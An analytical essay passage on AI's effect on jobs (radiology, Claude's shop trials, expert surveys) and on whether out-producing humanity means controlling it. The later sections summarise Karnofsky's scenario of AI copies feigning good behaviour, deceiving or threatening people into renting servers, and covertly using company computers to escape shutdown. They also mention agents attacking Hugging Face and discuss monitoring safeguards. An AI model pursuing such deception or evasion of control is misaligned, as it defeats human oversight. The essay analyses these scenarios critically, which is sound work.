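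Ten years after the forecast, hospitals still want more radiologists. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 10% more after inflation. By then, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

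Garicano told Mounk that a radiologist spends just 30% of his time looking at scans. If AI took over all of that work and the radiologist spent the time on his other duties, he could handle about 43% more patients (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless demand grew by at least that much. Demand might well grow, because doctors tend to order more scans when scanning is cheaper and faster.

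The 30% is how much of the job would remain if AI could do nothing else, but AI may also learn to write reports and plan examinations, so the figure alone doesn't mean radiologists' jobs are safe. However, most of the approved products detect only one or a few conditions, and a system trained at one hospital may do worse at another with different scanners. A hospital that bought a dozen products would still need someone to find everything they weren't designed to detect.

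Rules also matter, because regulators have approved most products only as aids to a doctor, and a hospital that relied on a machine alone would have to work out who is liable for its mistakes. Hospitals that have reorganised the work have reduced it considerably. Swedish breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial there, an AI system sorted the scans by risk, and only the highest-risk ones went to two radiologists. This cut the reading workload by 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers than with the usual method.

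Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his forecast about image analysis. But his advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that the job would disappear once AI took over that task, and that assumption has been wrong so far.

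### Claude as a shopkeeper

Running a small shop needs no expert skill, so it is a useful test of whether a system good at many separate tasks can combine them over time. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month it chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work.

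Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but its business lost money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. After an employee jokingly requested a metal cube and other customers asked for them too, Claude sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic staff a discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

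In a second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to simple procedures, such as making Claude check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second AI, acting as chief executive, helped less, and it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Claude also considered a contract to buy onions in advance at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

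Claude could easily have avoided most of its mistakes if they had been presented as separate questions. If a test had asked whether a shop should sell a product for less than it cost, Claude would almost certainly have said no. It struggled to apply this knowledge week after week with customers who enjoyed talking it into bad deals. Judging tasks one at a time misses this ability unless running the business is one of the tasks.

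The trials don't show that the difficulty will last. Anthropic's own staff were the customers, and they probably tried harder to trick the shopkeeper than ordinary shoppers would. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Results improved within months as both the models and the organisation around them got better, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

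AI researchers give very different answers about tasks and occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), one of several surveys by the research group AI Impacts, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others were asked the same about every occupation.

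| Survey | Even chance of "every task" | Even chance of "every occupation" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two 2023 dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, unless occupations contain something that isn't a task. The role objection can't explain the difference, because both questions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Slow adoption can't explain it either, since the questions covered only what machines would be able to do.

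Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest that the wording may have influenced the answers. Researchers given the occupation question had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before thinking of one that machines would take over especially late. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon's day is likely to remember difficulties such as a frightened patient or a missing instrument, which people are less likely to think of when asked about "every task".

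If this is right, people who reason from tasks to whole jobs tend to think only of the tasks that are easy to name and test, and mistake that list for a complete one. Someone who starts by picturing the whole job may make the opposite error, seeing one vague skill and overlooking how far the job divides into parts that a machine could do. The survey shows that experts don't treat "every task" as equivalent to "every occupation", even when the definitions make the two nearly the same, but it can't show which group of researchers was closer to the truth.

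Different researchers answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't prove that any one person held both views. But the groups were chosen at random, and the gap has appeared in all three surveys. The panellists Cotra questioned about AI and jobs may have been thinking similarly. The 2023 dates are probably outdated, because the researchers gave them when GPT-4 was the best model available.

### Lasting limits or a delay

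Larger results may have lagged behind performance on tasks because something other than skill at tasks will always limit them. It's also possible that this skill could achieve much more, but firms haven't yet reorganised to use it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a version of the second explanation in a July 2026 keynote, which appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argued that no milestone in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He said AI affects the economy in four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations change. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has barely begun even in software.

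Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that power could go wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the machines around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. He thinks firms that treat an AI agent as a drop-in replacement for a worker are repeating the owners' first mistake.

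Electricity took time to transform factories but did so in the end, so the example is good evidence for a delay and weak evidence for lasting limits. If AI follows the same path, we can infer little from full radiology departments and flat download figures about what will happen after firms reorganise. The example also can't show that people will keep an important part in the work, as Narayanan hopes, because an electric motor could never run the factory it powered.

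The speed of improvement is stronger evidence against his timetable than against his explanation. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than a year. Some of the rise came from more generous tests. According to Brand and Burnham, early systems had only an hour for each project, while the latest had up to 24 hours. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the usual limit. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so much of the later rise probably came from better models.

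Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, reaching close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is a problem for the view that adoption is slow in general. Narayanan can reply that most of this adoption belongs to his third stage, because a person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without a firm having to reorganise.

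Narayanan's comparison with electric motors has a more serious weakness. An AI system superior at research and management could help redesign the organisations that use it, whereas electric motors couldn't help owners work out how to rearrange a factory. New firms could also start with a suitable design and skip the reorganisation. Both would shorten the delay but not eliminate it, because people and governments would still have to agree to the changes. Narayanan makes an exception for a future break with past patterns, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think even that would suddenly end everyone's work.

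Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI's abilities jump suddenly. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little evidence of "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly masters a narrow set of tasks, and much more evidence of a "rising tide", in which it gradually improves at most tasks. This supports Narayanan's view that no single milestone will change everything overnight. But such broad improvement also counts against the view that a fixed set of tasks will be left for people, at least among text-based tasks.

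The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that, since the release of ChatGPT, employment of early-career American workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. It has not fallen in the same way among older workers or in less exposed occupations, so total employment has changed little. Junior jobs may consist mostly of tasks that AI can do, while senior jobs include many that it can't. Or perhaps firms are cutting junior hiring first because that is easier than dismissing experienced staff, and will cut other jobs later.

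Garicano told Mounk early in 2026 that the number of translators had not dropped, although everyone had expected their work to disappear. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours of work on Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied the projects for the Remote Labor Index. Both companies benefit from this finding, and clients may be using AI in projects that were always going to be large. Still, it isn't what one would expect if AI were already replacing freelancers on most projects.

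Delay and unfinished tasks together explain more of the record than lasting limits do. The shop improved within months, scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising fast, and Swedish hospitals reorganised radiologists' reading and saved much of the time it took. The clearest candidate for a lasting limit is users' time and attention, which better programming can't increase.

Researchers could separate the explanations by having a group of firms use the same 2026 model for five years. If the firms' results kept improving as they reorganised, delay was the problem. If the results soon levelled off, something else was holding them back, and switching some firms to a newer model would show whether the cause was a task the old model did badly. Lasting limits would become more likely only if the newer model made no difference either.

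If AI's benefits are delayed because firms haven't yet reorganised around it, a company founded around AI should pull far ahead of established competitors that use the same model, since it has no old procedures to replace. If its gains level off at the same point, failure to reorganise wasn't what limited the older firms.

In radiology, the rules can vary while the technology stays the same. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in 2022 to report on normal chest X-rays without a doctor reading them. If hospitals that use such systems this way need far fewer radiologists than hospitals with the same software and stricter rules, then the rules were limiting how far AI could replace radiologists. If they need just as many, the radiologists must be doing something valuable that is missing from the list of tasks.

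## Whether producing more than humanity means controlling it

The five-premise argument shows at most that copies of an AI system could produce more than humanity does. It doesn't show that they would have control, which here means being able to decide what happens even when others object. A group can have some control over work it doesn't do. Health regulators read no X-rays, but they have some control over radiology because they decide which machines may report on X-rays without a doctor.

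### What turns output into control

Ownership is the most direct way to turn output into control, since the owner of a machine usually owns what it makes and decides what it makes next. If AI did nearly all the work, nearly all income would go to its owners, as in Restrepo's model. The owners would gain much control, but the AI systems would gain none unless they could own property.

Legal authority limits what owners can do. A parliament produces nothing that anyone buys, but it can tax a data centre or order it to close. Its authority depends on people recognising it, and sometimes on force. If the owner ignores an order to close, somebody has to go in and switch off the machines.

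Anyone who can withhold what others need also has power over them. In the earlier example with ten AI-hours for every hour of human labour, output would fall by 1% if every human worker went on strike and by 99% if all the AI stopped. Whoever could stop the AI would therefore have enormous bargaining power. That might be the owner, the government or the electricity company. The AI itself would have that power only if it was prepared to refuse work and its owner couldn't replace it with a more obedient copy.

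The most productive group doesn't always rule. In the thirteenth century, Song China was probably the most productive economy in the world, with tens of millions of people, printed books, paper money and gunpowder weapons. The Mongols numbered perhaps a million, most of them herders. They defeated the last of the Song in 1279, after more than forty years of war, and ruled China until 1368. People in the former Song lands went on producing much of the empire's wealth, but ranked lowest of its four classes of subjects. The Mongols, who didn't have better engineers of their own, used other people's, including Persian specialists who built catapults for the siege of Xiangyang and a Song defector who helped create their river fleet.

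An AI system that outproduced humanity could, like the conquered Song, work for people who controlled it. But the Song lost because their enemy was stronger in war, and a system better than people at engineering would presumably be good at designing weapons.

### Numbers instead of genius

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that AI systems no more capable than skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The usual argument is that a superintelligence could also do this by inventing new weapons, breaking into computers all over the world and manipulating people.

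He takes his numbers from a forecasting report by Cotra and assumes that developers build the first human-level system in about 2036. It has no body but can do anything a remote worker can. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces. The copies could then find ways to run on less computing and earn money to rent more computers, which might raise their number into the billions.

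The number of copies is the computing used in training divided by the computing one copy needs for a year. If training took 10³¹ operations and a copy needed 10¹⁵ a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year, there could be roughly 300 million copies. By the estimates Restrepo cites, all the world's computers in 2023 could have matched only 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Running 300 million copies at once, even at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would take about 300 times the computing that existed then. If the world's computing doubled every year, it would grow that much in just over eight years, so Karnofsky's figure is possible for the 2030s but depends on copies needing less computing than those estimates of a brain suggest.

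Karnofsky argues that the AI copies would avoid having their servers switched off by behaving well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them, and the authorities would have trouble noticing because the property would officially belong to humans. Or they might appear to work for their company while using its computers for their own plans. From a safe base they could make money, recruit more allies and develop weapons, until attacking them became as risky as attacking some small countries is today. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

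Karnofsky leaves the question of why AI systems would attack for other essays and asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, especially his reply to the objection that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would keep each other in check. He says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true if nearly all the AIs are on the same side. If 1% of 300 million copies turned against people, those 3 million would have to hide from 297 million copies that were helping the police.

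Copies of one model may well be loyal or disloyal together, though, because they share the same training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on a shared mistake about a test, which is far from wanting to overthrow humanity, but the attack suggests that many copies can go wrong at once. A world with many different models would be safer in this respect than one where everybody used the same model.

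### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. AI could weaken both influences.

The economy now runs in a loop. Firms make coffee because people want it and have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loop to break in stages:

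1. AI becomes better and cheaper than workers. Firms switch to it, all the more readily because they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it.
2. Workers lose income and buy less, so firms have less reason to make what they want.
3. Firms let AI choose investments and suppliers, because competitors that wait for human approval are slower.
4. Employers and young people stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which makes it harder to bring people back.

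People might still be rich, through shares or government payments, while having little say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic necessities because AI firms outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on.

The money workers lose goes to the owners of AI, who are people too, but competition may reduce how much of it they spend on human wants. Suppose that two companies each start with $100 million and earn 10% a year. One pays half its profits to its shareholders, who spend the money on themselves, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the first company is worth $1.1 billion and the second $11.7 billion, or 91% of the total. This can happen without anyone planning it, but the second company also has shareholders, who could vote at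 any time to spend its wealth on people. Owners as a group lose control only if they can no longer understand or overrule the AI that manages their property. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI work would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex to oversee. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from AI doing most of the work.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create, pass on and select ideas, a belief could do more damage to people and still survive. AI could also test many versions of a message to find the most addictive or most divisive one, and leave people less time to learn to resist it. AI companions might become many people's main source of affection and advice, since they can offer more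 patience than most friends.

The best existing example is rather mild. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared its replies online, journalists wrote about them, and the stories became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, can adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. However, Sydney spread largely because people found it entertaining, so the example doesn't show that an idea can yet spread without human interest.

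Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep them reasonably content. Automated forces might not refuse, and automated surveillance might stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue, but voters would have little to decide if politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws.

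"Rentier states", which live mainly off income such as oil revenue, offer some evidence. Their governments tend to be less responsive to citizens, whose taxes they don't need, and they can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may make a big difference. Every government so far has needed human soldiers and officials, so these cases don't show what would happen if one didn't.

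Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on governments to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect themselves from governments, can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, people no longer depend on employers, but the state gains power over them just when it needs them least. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. As a result, every AI system could do what its user asks and people still might not be able to change where society is going. They would then have lost control without anyone else gaining it.

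*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is reasonable, since mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict data centres, and unrest could disrupt the supply of chips. An interruption would give people a chance to recover influence, but they would have to act before they lost the votes, money or jobs they needed to do so.

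### Capability, power and people with AI

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a very capable system will naturally become powerful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will likely increase indefinitely. They describe a sequence in which greater capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly try to prevent the second step by making powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first by limiting the power that even a very capable system has.

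Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided people. Modern humans have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people aided by AI.

This is a strong argument against any single system dominating. A new system that outperformed every expert would still face eight billion people with all the other AI systems, including some only slightly worse. If people could also use the new system, they could copy its answer whenever it was better than theirs, so apart from cost and delay, they would never do worse than the system alone.

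However, people can match an AI's results without being in control. A chess player who copies an engine's every move can draw against that engine, but the engine is choosing the moves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the human adds hardly anything in chess, but they consider chess unusual because fast calculation matters so much. In most work, people might keep control by setting the goal, as a driver does when she types in a destination and lets the navigation system choose the route. This works as long as she notices if the car is going somewhere else. It also assumes that the AI helping people isn't working against them, but in Karnofsky's scenario it is.

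Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say control would be much easier if AI can't greatly outperform people who use it, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded. If they are wrong about persuasion, their confidence about control has less support, since a system that could talk its supervisors into anything would weaken most human safeguards.

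They propose regular audits, monitoring that alerts people to unusual behaviour, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and access limited to what each system needs. These safeguards don't require a person to approve every action. They admit that under such a rule, either the person would approve actions without properly checking them or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect firms to adopt these safeguards because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they expect regulators to fill the gaps.

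Self-driving cars support this expectation. Waymo had the best safety record and became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence after worse results and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would probably look more like social media, because nobody could say which day voters stopped mattering, whereas a car crash has a known date, place and manufacturer.

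In a later guide, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly mock the belief that AGI will dissolve human institutions. They are right that a law doesn't lapse because someone has built a better machine, but governments can change the law, as the United Kingdom did with its rule on automated decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also excludes military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis, so it leaves out much of what would matter if control depended on force.

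### Could the machines manage alone?

People can also limit an AI system's power by refusing to work for it, as long as it needs them. AI systems would no longer need people if they were self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, meaning that their population could keep copying itself if every human died. As she points out in Planned Obsolescence, AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves.

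Another of her posts in Planned Obsolescence separates three thresholds. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all in it without people, "parity" when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. Machines can do most of the work in a field without reaching even adequacy. Modern farming would probably lose well over 90% of its output without its machines, but it would lose all of it without people, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves.

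Cotra applies these thresholds separately to AI research and AI production. Superiority in science, engineering and mathematics might be enough for supremacy in research. Production also includes all the physical work of making, powering and repairing the machines. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AI systems would then learn physical skills from much less data, and production would depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

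In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers a self-sufficient AI population plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated this with her in *Asterisk*, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because they have bad brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human hands, and that cost and repairs matter just as much. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week is a poor replacement for a human body that can work for 30 years. He expects firms to use cheaper specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest. Those people would have to be in many places, because a fault at a mine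 in Chile requires a person or machine at that mine.

Even with a perfect design, building enough robots would take time. If factories made 10,000 good robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth, provided none wore out. So ten years is possible if ten million robots are enough and production of useful ones starts soon.

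Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. An AI could be better at physics than any of them and still lack this knowledge. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on it, and that a sufficiently capable system could rediscover it through experiments. Both of Cotra's points are plausible, but a system that has to rediscover how to run its own chip factories needs enough working chips to last until it succeeds.

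Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. This dependence protects people less than it might seem to, because power-station workers who cut off the data centres might also lose their pay and the services they rely on, and they would have to agree to act together. It would protect people even less if AI needed only a few thousand of them, whom it could bribe or coerce. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

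If AI became self-sufficient, people could no longer stop it by withholding their work, but it still might not control anything. Cotra thinks that once AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world "if they wanted to". Whether they would want to is a separate question, as in Karnofsky's argument.

### What else the step to control needs

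The step from producing more than humanity to controlling it requires further premises about goals, ownership, law, and force. Which premises it requires depends on how people lose control.

| How people lose control | Goals | Ownership | Law and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize it | Most AI systems share an aim that people oppose | They obtain computers and factories that people can't shut down | They can defeat or deter police and armies |
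| It drains away gradually | Competition rewards handing decisions to AI, whatever the AI's aims | Owners can't overrule the AI that manages their property | Governments no longer need citizens, and voters can't reverse this |
| A few people use AI to rule everyone else | The AI obeys those few | They own or command the best systems | Courts, rivals and soldiers can't stop them |

Some of these premises conflict. An AI that obeys its owner makes AI seizing power less likely but rule by a few people more likely. Spreading AI among many owners makes it harder for a few people to rule, but it increases the competition that drives gradual loss of control. Secure property rights would stop an AI from taking what people own, which is Yudkowsky's worry about trade, but they would also protect an owner who used AI to gain power over everyone else.

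Greater output makes several of the premises easier to satisfy, since wealth buys computers, lobbyists and weapons. But none of the premises requires superiority at every task. Karnofsky's copies are only as capable as skilled people, and the Mongols relied on engineers from the countries they conquered. A system that was superhuman only at software engineering might gain a great deal of control by threatening the kind of attack on the financial system that Jones describes. A government could also give control away by letting an AI system run its tax office, police and army with no means of taking them back, even if the system did those jobs worse than the officials it replaced.
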